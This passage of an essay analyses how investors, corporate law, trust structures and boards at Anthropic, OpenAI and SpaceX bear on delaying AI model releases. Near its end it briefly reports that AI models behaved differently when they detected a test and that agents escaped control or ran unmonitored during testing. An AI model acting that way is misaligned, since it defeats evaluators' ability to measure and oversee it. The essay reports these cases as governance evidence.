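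For Anthropic, 5% may be too low. On 23 November its shares fell while the Nasdaq 100 index gained 5.8%, helped by Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) considered two possible explanations: the company's governance and the supply of shares that insiders could sell.

Share prices also respond only to surprises. If investors already expect a cautious company to delay a model now and then, its share price may not move when it delays one, even though the delay costs money.

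### The first trading day after the slowdown calls

Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk soon agreed with him. Investors could not respond until Monday. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) and *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reported share price changes at that day's close. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported late-morning changes for the large technology companies.

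| Company | Move on 14 September | Time | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Close | Major investor in OpenAI |
| ASML | −6% | Close | Makes equipment for chip factories |
| AMD | −4% | Close | Sells AI chips |
| Nvidia | −3.3% | Close | Sells AI chips |
| SpaceX | −2% | Close | Builds models and sells computing power |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Late morning | Buys chips and rents out computing power |
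| Meta | +1.4% | Late morning | Buys chips and builds models |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Late morning | Buys chips and rents out computing power |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Late morning | Buys chips and builds models |

Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why investors might treat these companies differently. Nvidia's revenue depends on its customers building more data centers. If progress in AI slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop building and keep earning money from the ones they already have. Their spending would fall faster than their revenue, leaving them with more cash. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which also raised its cash flow.

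The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close. Both belong to the S&P 500's communication services sector, which finished up 2.79%, while technology shares fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Several software companies rose more, including Autodesk, by 7.8%, and Intuit, by 5.5%. Choe noted that these companies' shares had fallen earlier on fears that AI-powered competitors would take their business, so slower progress in frontier AI would give them more time.

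Oil prices, government bond yields and the expected chance of an interest-rate rise also went up that day. They help explain why the whole market fell, but not why chip makers fell while software companies rose. SoftBank's share price is harder to interpret, because Altman had said the same weekend that OpenAI would probably not list until 2027, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell any of its OpenAI shares.

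The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.56%, so with a β of 1, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.7%. That figure may understate the effect of the slowdown calls, because Nvidia and other AI companies make up a large part of the index. Even so, the index fell much less than on 22 October, another bad day for AI shares, when it dropped 2.6%, according to AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026).

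Investors may have reacted mildly because they doubted that the companies would slow down. Luria himself doubted it, since none of the companies had announced a halt to training. If investors thought there was a one in ten chance of a real slowdown, Nvidia's 2.7% fall would imply that they expected a slowdown to cut its share price by 27%.

### What the September reaction implies for a model builder

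Alphabet and Meta can cut spending and rely on advertising revenue. Anthropic earns its money from the models themselves and has already committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so it could save only on capacity it hasn't yet ordered. By Luria's reasoning, an industry-wide slowdown would help Anthropic much less than it would help Alphabet, though Anthropic would at least not lose customers to OpenAI.

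It might lose some to companies that ignored the slowdown. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argued that Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down. China's Zhipu raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading in September, and no other American company offered a close substitute. SpaceX also runs a rocket business and sells computing power, so its 2% fall may reflect fears about either its AI models or its computing sales. The September moves therefore give no direct evidence of how investors would value a company that depends on selling new models.

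Private investors had heard Anthropic discuss slowing down before its IPO. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reported that in June, shortly after raising $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, the company suggested that the world should have the option of a pause. Its record IPO five months later valued the company at less than many had expected, but talk of a pause evidently didn't drive investors away.

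### Alphabet's fall in February 2023

Investors reacted much more strongly when Google appeared to be falling behind. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. The next day, journalists pointed out an error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, which had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 1.7%, so the abnormal return was about −6%, assuming a β of 1.

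Investors seem to have taken Google's mistake about a telescope as a sign that the company might lose search users to Microsoft, since the mistake itself could not have directly cost Google anything like $100 billion. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including misstated figures from a clothing retailer's accounts, but its shares did not fall by a comparable amount when a researcher pointed out the errors a week later.

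Managers could see the fall in Google's shares as a reason to check a chatbot before showing it to the public, since investors were reacting to a poor answer, or as a reason to release it sooner, since investors also worried that Google was behind. Google had begun hurrying to release Bard before its shares fell, so the fall can't have been the original cause of the rush.

News of strong rivals has also moved AI shares since then. Nvidia lost 17% in one day in January 2025, when investors feared that a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would reduce demand for chips. In July 2026, a new model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, added to a fall in which Nvidia lost 2.2% and the chip maker TSMC lost 7.3% (Choe, 2026, *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping*). Investors who react like this to a rival's progress would probably dislike a delay that lets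 a rival get ahead.

### Anthropic's delay and its first weeks of trading

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety work. The models already on sale were unaffected.

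The six-week pause in pretraining was a real setback for Anthropic in its race with other developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay, so it is unclear whether it did so before or after its shares began trading.

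The shares were already rising before most investors could have read about the delay. At 9:47 a.m. in New York, 17 minutes after trading opened, *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported a gain of 8.85%, more than half of that day's eventual rise. It linked the gain to rumors of better-than-expected revenue in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reported the delay at 11:21. Amodei's essay may have appeared earlier than that, so the timing doesn't completely separate the effect of the delay from that of the rumors. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that investors were also waiting for a cybersecurity announcement from the company.

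Anthropic's share price had been swinging widely since its first day:

| Date | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | First day of trading; offer price of $83 |
| 24 November | $81.92 at the close | Nasdaq Composite down nearly 1.5% |
| 27 November | About $92 at the close | Shares up 11% |
| 30 November | About $106 at the close | Revenue rumors; training delay |
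| 3 December | About $120 | Record high of $123.18 during the day |

The shares rose about 46% between 24 November and 3 December. Investors can't have learned enough about Anthropic's safety practice in six trading days to explain that rise, and if a delay lowered the company's value by a few percent, the effect would be impossible to detect among price moves this large.

The true cost may be smaller still. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.1% of its value. The loss would be larger if computing bills still arrived on the old schedule, and much larger if customers left permanently for a rival. With daily noise of 5% in the share price, a researcher would need about 160 similar delays to detect a 1.1% loss reliably.

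Companies can also choose when to announce a delay. Anthropic's announcement came after a strong Friday and amid favorable rumors about sales. There is no evidence that Amodei timed it that way, but if managers tend to disclose delays when other news is good, event studies will underestimate the cost of caution.

Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told clients that he expected no "material impacts" on revenue from the delay, though longer delays could change that. He said Anthropic's record had already led investors to expect short delays. His comment suggests that a reputation for caution may protect a company from a bad reaction. Investors may also have learned so little from the price because they had allowed for some delays when they bought the shares.

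Most analysts have focused on Anthropic's growth. Chittum (2026), in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*, reported target prices of $120 from Wedbush, $135 from Canaccord Genuity and $150 from Needham. Needham's analyst thought the world had never seen such growth at this scale. Goldman Sachs forecast that revenue would rise from roughly $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027. By 1 December, at least a dozen analysts recommended buying the shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling.

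These forecasts give Anthropic more to lose if one delay turns into several. Ken Mahoney, who runs an investment firm and advised against buying, worried about how the company would earn enough to justify its infrastructure commitments. He cited an estimate that this would take more than $600 billion in annual revenue, over four times Goldman's figure for 2027. An investor who shares his concern has reason to see a long delay as a threat to the company's finances, even if there is a good reason for the delay.

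### Accidents and dangerous abilities

The best-known AI safety failures of 2025 and 2026, including Grok's sexualized images and the break-in at Hugging Face, mostly happened at companies that weren't publicly traded. A researcher could use SoftBank's share price after the break-in as a rough substitute for OpenAI's, but SoftBank has many other investments.

News that a model is dangerous can attract investors because it also suggests that the model is powerful. Anthropic's shares reached a record high on 3 December while investors were weighing warnings about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), American agencies had said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the systems in use. Some investors may have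 been relieved, and others may have expected companies to spend more on Anthropic's models to defend themselves.

Meta offers a clearer example of a safety failure at a listed company. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, and a US senator opened an investigation. Meta's share price barely changed on the day of the report or the day after.

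Investors may have thought the harm was limited, or that Meta would pay for little of it. Meta was also worth almost $2 trillion, so a $2 billion penalty would have cut its value by only about 0.1%. Even if investors had fully priced in such a penalty, the drop would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

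## Who can delay a release, and what the law lets them do

If Anthropic's shares fell on news of a delayed model, unhappy shareholders could sell or sue, but a court would almost certainly refuse to order the release. An IPO doesn't change what directors owe to shareholders, though many people believe the law makes listed companies put profit first. Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders, binds the directors of private companies too. People often cite two rulings for a profit-first rule, against Ford in 1919 and the directors of Craigslist in 2010, but both concerned private companies.

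### What ordinary directors can decide

American courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who wants a judge to consider whether a decision was wise must first overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or hardly looked at the facts.

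In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a suit by a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs, the only major-league baseball team without floodlights at its stadium. The shareholder argued that night games would bring in larger crowds. He said the club's president, Philip Wrigley, considered baseball a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighborhood. The judges found no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and they didn't decide whether Wrigley was right. They noted that a declining neighborhood could hurt the club in the long run.

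The Ford and Craigslist cases show the limits of this freedom. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to more people. Michigan's supreme court ordered his company to pay out about $19 million, but it let him build a huge new plant because judges are not business experts. Craigslist's founders had adopted a defense against their minority shareholder, eBay, and were open about doing so to preserve the site as a community service. A Delaware judge struck the defense down because directors of a for-profit company can't use such measures to protect a purpose unrelated to shareholders' interests.

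Delaware law matters most for AI companies because Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are all incorporated there. The state's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide cases without juries, hears most disputes about directors' duties.

In practice, the law limits the reasons directors can give for a delay more than it limits the delay itself. In the earlier example, a delay costs a company $1.7 billion but reduces its own expected losses from an accident by $1 billion, and everyone's combined losses by $5.5 billion. Directors of an ordinary company would risk a lawsuit if they recorded that they were giving up $700 million of shareholders' money purely to protect strangers. They would be fairly safe if they sincerely concluded that the company could lose its customers' trust after an accident, even if they couldn't estimate how much that would cost.

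A public-spirited mission statement doesn't change those limits. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, so DeepMind's mission gives Alphabet's directors no new legal duty to the public.

Directors can lose the business judgment rule's protection by deciding carelessly. In 1985, Delaware's supreme court found that the directors of the railcar company Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they approved a sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, without studying what the company was worth. Most large companies have since adopted charter terms that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A board considering a delay is safest if it reads the test results, asks how waiting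 would affect the company and records its reasons.

### The duty to get the best price in a sale

Delaware law comes closest to requiring directors to maximize shareholders' money when they sell control of an ordinary company. In 1985, the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon favored one buyer over a higher bidder. Delaware's supreme court held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors' job was to get the best price for shareholders, a rule now named after Revlon. Judges also examine how directors run such a sale more closely than they examine everyday decisions.

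The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example of conflict between profit and the public good. Twitter's directors accepted $54.20 a share in cash. When Musk tried to withdraw, they sued to make him complete the purchase, regardless of what they thought he would do with the network.

The Revlon duty doesn't apply when a board postpones a product, even if the share price falls. Delaware's supreme court held in 1989, in a dispute over the media company Time, that directors didn't have to abandon a long-term plan to give shareholders a quick gain. But the duty could apply if a struggling AI company sold control. The board of an ordinary company would then have to favor the bidder that paid shareholders more, even if that bidder planned to close the safety team.

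### The duty to watch for dangers and the Boeing directors' suit

Directors also have a duty to monitor grave risks. Under Delaware rulings that began in 1996 with Caremark, a case brought by a health-care company's shareholders, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, or if they have one but knowingly ignore its warnings.

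These suits rarely succeed, because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor supervision. Delaware's Supreme Court made them somewhat easier to bring in 2019, in a case against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. The court reasoned that food safety is too important to a company that sells only ice cream for the board to leave it entirely to managers.

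Shareholders, including New York State's pension fund, used the same reasoning against Boeing's directors after the two 737 MAX crashes. They first obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of Boeing's records under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect a company's records. According to their complaint, before the second crash the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss it regularly. The complaint also said the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and didn't seriously consider grounding the aircraft after it.

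In September 2021 a judge ruled that the claims against the directors could go ahead. Two months later the directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety and to create an office where employees could raise safety concerns.

The directors' insurers paid the settlement, which was about 1% of what the 737 MAX crisis cost Boeing. The money went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. The crash victims' families received nothing from it. So the case gives directors a reason to hold meetings about safety and keep good records, but the financial threat to them personally was small.

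An AI company's board would find it hard to argue that the dangers of its models were a minor matter. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so a claim against its directors would probably have to show that they ignored a warning. The claim would be stronger if they had let the company break a law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly, and few laws yet specify how much testing an AI model needs.

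### What changes at a public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

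Faced with the same $1.7 billion delay, a PBC's directors could record that waiting would cost shareholders $700 million overall but was still right because it protected the public. They wouldn't have to present the decision as good for business. But the law doesn't say how much weight to give each interest, so they could also weigh all three and decide to release the model. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* accurately says that PBC law gives the company's board "legal latitude". Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

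The statute protects directors of a public benefit corporation from most challenges to how they balance competing interests. It treats them as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict. The protection applies whether directors delay a release or hurry it.

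Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, even if the company's conduct harms other people. At a private PBC, they must together own at least 2% of the company. At a listed one, they must together own at least 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. Its last funding round before the IPO valued the company at $965 billion, which made a 2% stake worth about $19 billion. At the first day's closing price, a shareholder would have needed about 20,600 shares, worth $2 million. A pension fund, a wealthy safety campaigner or an investor who thought the company too cautious could afford that. Any of them would still have to show that the directors fell outside the statute's protection.

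### *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*

There is little case law on these rules, although the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on stock markets or plan to. The first ruling on PBC directors' fiduciary duties came on 29 July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to students.

MPower's loan agreements required it to hold a minimum amount of cash by 31 January 2025, and it couldn't raise enough. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered funding. They already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its shares, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its directors. One day before the deadline, the lenders raised their offer from $15 million to $20 million and asked for the right to convert their debt into shares.

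The Tilden directors stepped aside, and a committee of three other directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for better offers. It approved a deal in which the lenders would provide roughly $28 million. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, converting the debt would cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%. The lenders also gained the right to appoint most of the board. Shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a deal worth more to them.

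Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit. He held that the Revlon duty to get the best price can't bind PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance three interests. He left open whether judges should still examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than an everyday decision, perhaps by asking whether the directors' balancing fell within a range of reasonableness. He didn't need to decide, because the statute already protected the committee. The shareholders had accepted that its members had no conflict of interest, and their detailed complaints were all about price. Cook reasoned that shareholders must address all three interests to show that PBC directors were uninformed.

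The shareholders also failed to show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook treated that test as requiring proof that the company had received essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received money it badly needed.

Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco concluded in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that PBC boards should have significant protection and flexibility if they act rationally and follow a sound process. All three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, one of the law firms on Anthropic's IPO. Another firm warned in a memo, published as *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), that becoming a PBC "is not a free pass" and advised directors to record which interests they considered.

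If another judge applied Cook's reasoning to a delayed AI model, a complaint based only on lost revenue would probably fail. A complaint about a rushed release might fail for a similar reason if it were based only on danger to the public. But MPower's directors had accepted money to keep a small lender in business. Nobody claimed that they had sacrificed shareholders' money to protect outsiders, so Cook didn't have to decide how far a PBC can go in doing that. Delaware's supreme court could also disagree with him.

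### How a delay would pass through Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgment on the company's risk assessments and the release plans that follow from them, according to Sharma. If testers find something odd a week before a release and ask for two more months, these two officers can delay the model if both want to wait. Sharma describes no rule requiring the board, the trust or the shareholders to approve the delay.

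Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. If he still holds the job, he is one of the two people who make the release decision, and each owns more than $20 billion of the company's shares.

If the chief executive wants to release the model despite objections, the board could stop the release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier says in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he found no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. Under Delaware law, though, the board has ultimate authority over the company and can overrule or replace the chief executive. But the directors have to learn of the disagreement before the release, and the chief executive has little reason to tell them about it.

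A request to delay a release by two months would naturally go to the board's safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. In late October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust had appointed both to the board. Drug companies often wait years for trial results, so Narasimhan's experience may help him judge such a request, though running Novartis may limit the time he can give it.

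Some releases do need approval from both the board and the trust. Sharma reports that this applies when Anthropic's case for release relies heavily on the argument that its model adds relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. This requirement limits the company's use of its competitor clause. But someone has to decide when a case relies "heavily" on that argument, and managers who want to avoid a vote could emphasize their safeguards more. Sharma asks who would make sure that managers get the required approvals first.

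### What the trust and the founders control

Voting power at Anthropic depends on five classes of shares, according to its prospectus and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters |
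| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. The founders hold a share with 50.1% of the vote, which lets them choose the other three. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. While the share exists, public shareholders can't replace any director against the founders' wishes, even if they all vote together.

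The trust's majority could be weaker than it sounds. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke tied votes, so he could have decided whether to delay a model if the trust's three directors had wanted to and the others had not. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

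The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is mainly known for research on AI safety, so they would probably depend on others to tell them whether an odd test result was serious.

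The trustees' power is also a slow way to stop a single release. Except in cases that need their approval, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, before the model went on sale. They are better placed to shape the company over several years, by choosing directors who expect to hear about safety problems early and would replace a chief executive who hid them.

### Could the founders and employees remove the trust?

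The seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, NPR reported. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita said that in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz read the prospectus similarly. Employees own enough of the company to care a great deal about the outcome.

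Any one of the seven founders can save the trust by refusing to remove it. If each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to remove it, all seven would agree a little less than half the time. But their decisions wouldn't be independent, because they have worked together for years, two are brother and sister, and they would hear the same arguments about why the trustees were wrong. The trustees might also give way before a vote because they knew the founders could win it.

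Anthropic defends the arrangement in its prospectus by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says the provisions for changing the structure preserve flexibility in case circumstances change. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He was not replying to Tallarita, and his promise doesn't remove the founders' power. The founders have given some evidence that they mean it by holding back Mythos and delaying the training of their next model. But they chose those delays themselves, and Tallarita is concerned about what happens when the trustees want to wait and the founders don't.

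A trust that nobody could remove would also have problems. In Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried called the independent board that the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought it "an ill-considered arrangement". He said its members could do great damage to Unilever and were hard to remove. Trustees might also mistakenly block a model that would have helped defenders repair their computer systems, and they would lose no money by doing so.

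Outside shareholders have little chance of defending the trust in court. Sharma reports that to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and must keep it throughout the case. This excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. If a third of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion shares carry no votes, 10% of the rest would be 1.2 billion shares, worth about $117 billion at the first day's close and more than all the IPO buyers combined would hold.

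The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can each bring their own case. But a dispute about two months of testing could end before a judge heard it. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022, the Court of Chancery expedited the case and still set the trial for October.

The IPO at least made these rules public. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's terms. The company then filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, so investors and critics can now see who has the power to enforce it.

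Anthropic's arrangement strongly protects the founders when they want to delay a model and shareholders don't, but it protects the public much less if the founders want to rush a release. Investors seem willing to accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Companies that many investors want to own can insist on such terms.

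### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper, the board was unusually well protected from investors. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, investors couldn't vote the directors out, and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

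Altman returned to OpenAI within five days. Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow him. Fortune reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Other investors pressed for his return, and without him a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

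OpenAI's directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make people work for that person. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, the nonprofit might have been left in control of a company with few researchers and no easy way to raise money. A believable threat of this was enough to give employees and investors leverage over the board.

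It is uncertain whether the OpenAI crisis was a defeat for safety, as people often describe it. Fortune wrote that the board had reportedly acted partly because of safety concerns, but according to Stokel-Walker, an outside review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. In either case, a board that gives staff no convincing reason for a drastic decision is likely to lose their support, and OpenAI's directors gave very little explanation that weekend.

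A two-month delay is also much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, and few engineers would resign over it. Some at Anthropic might be more likely to resign if the company rushed a release than if it delayed one. Employees' ability to quit can protect safety work when they care about it, as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently do.

If a similar crisis happened at a listed company, the share price would move as soon as trading opened, and the company would have to report the chief executive's dismissal to the SEC within four business days. Employees would not depend on one private deal to sell their shares, so they might be less desperate to rescue such a deal. But most would probably blame the board if the shares fell.

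### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds, according to a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general.

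If OpenAI's testers asked for two more months and Altman refused, the company's safety committee could order the delay directly, without first replacing any directors. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable general power to stop a release. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors can weigh the lost revenue against the danger. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made this restriction on OpenAI's directors a condition of letting the company's restructuring go ahead.

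Altman or someone he designates still makes the everyday release decisions at OpenAI. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the committee can step in only if it learns enough in time. Like Anthropic's board, it could miss a problem that managers don't report. California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents during testing. If that is true, it raises the question of how much the committee knew.

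Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's 26% stake adds to the problem, because a successful IPO would give the foundation far more money for its charitable work. OpenAI has tried to limit some people's ties to the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the company's board but can't vote.

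### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Before the merger with xAI, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of the votes. When the company listed, he kept control through shares with extra votes. He can delay a Grok model for as long as he likes, whatever other shareholders want. Directors who tried to stop him from releasing one would risk losing their seats.

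xAI began as a PBC in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. The change came two years before the IPO, so public shareholders can't have caused it. It also shows that a company can abandon its PBC status when its owners no longer want it.

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A Texas law passed the next year wrote the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. It also let them bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a minimum percentage of the company, which the company can set as high as 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, a shareholder would need $30 billion of stock to meet a 3% minimum. The pension funds that sued Boeing's directors in Delaware didn't have to meet a minimum like this.

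## Disclosure, lawsuits and outside checks

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sue a company that lied to them about safety, and a stock market listing makes such suits much easier to bring. Listing also requires the company to publish facts it could once keep private, protects some employees who report wrongdoing, and lets investors put proposals to a vote. Besides the money an IPO raises, these are the main reasons to think going public could improve safety practice. These measures work better against a company that misleads people about its safety work than against one that openly does very little.

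### What Anthropic's filing revealed

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the whole filing is 335 pages long. Much of the new information in it was commercial, but some of that information bears on safety. Fried's (2026) *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this activity was distillation, in which a rival queries a model an enormous number of times to train its own.

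Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was about $33 billion, so the rule-breaking customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Enforcing the rules fully could therefore cost about as much as the two-month delay in the earlier example. Investors and regulators now have a figure they can ask about every year, which they lacked when the company was private.

Gadinis (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test* that Anthropic also told investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every place where the models run. Nolan highlighted a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If so, Anthropic can't count on insurers to inspect its safety work and charge more when that work is poor, as they do in many other dangerous industries.

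Anthropic had already disclosed the most damaging facts about its safety practice in a risk report published in August, while it was still private. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It also disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, listed other lapses, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

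Anthropic had already submitted its draft IPO papers by then and may have wanted to get bad news out before selling shares. But the company was evidently willing to report on itself without that motive. A year before the IPO, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from the company's models, and it was published alongside an independent review by the testing group METR.

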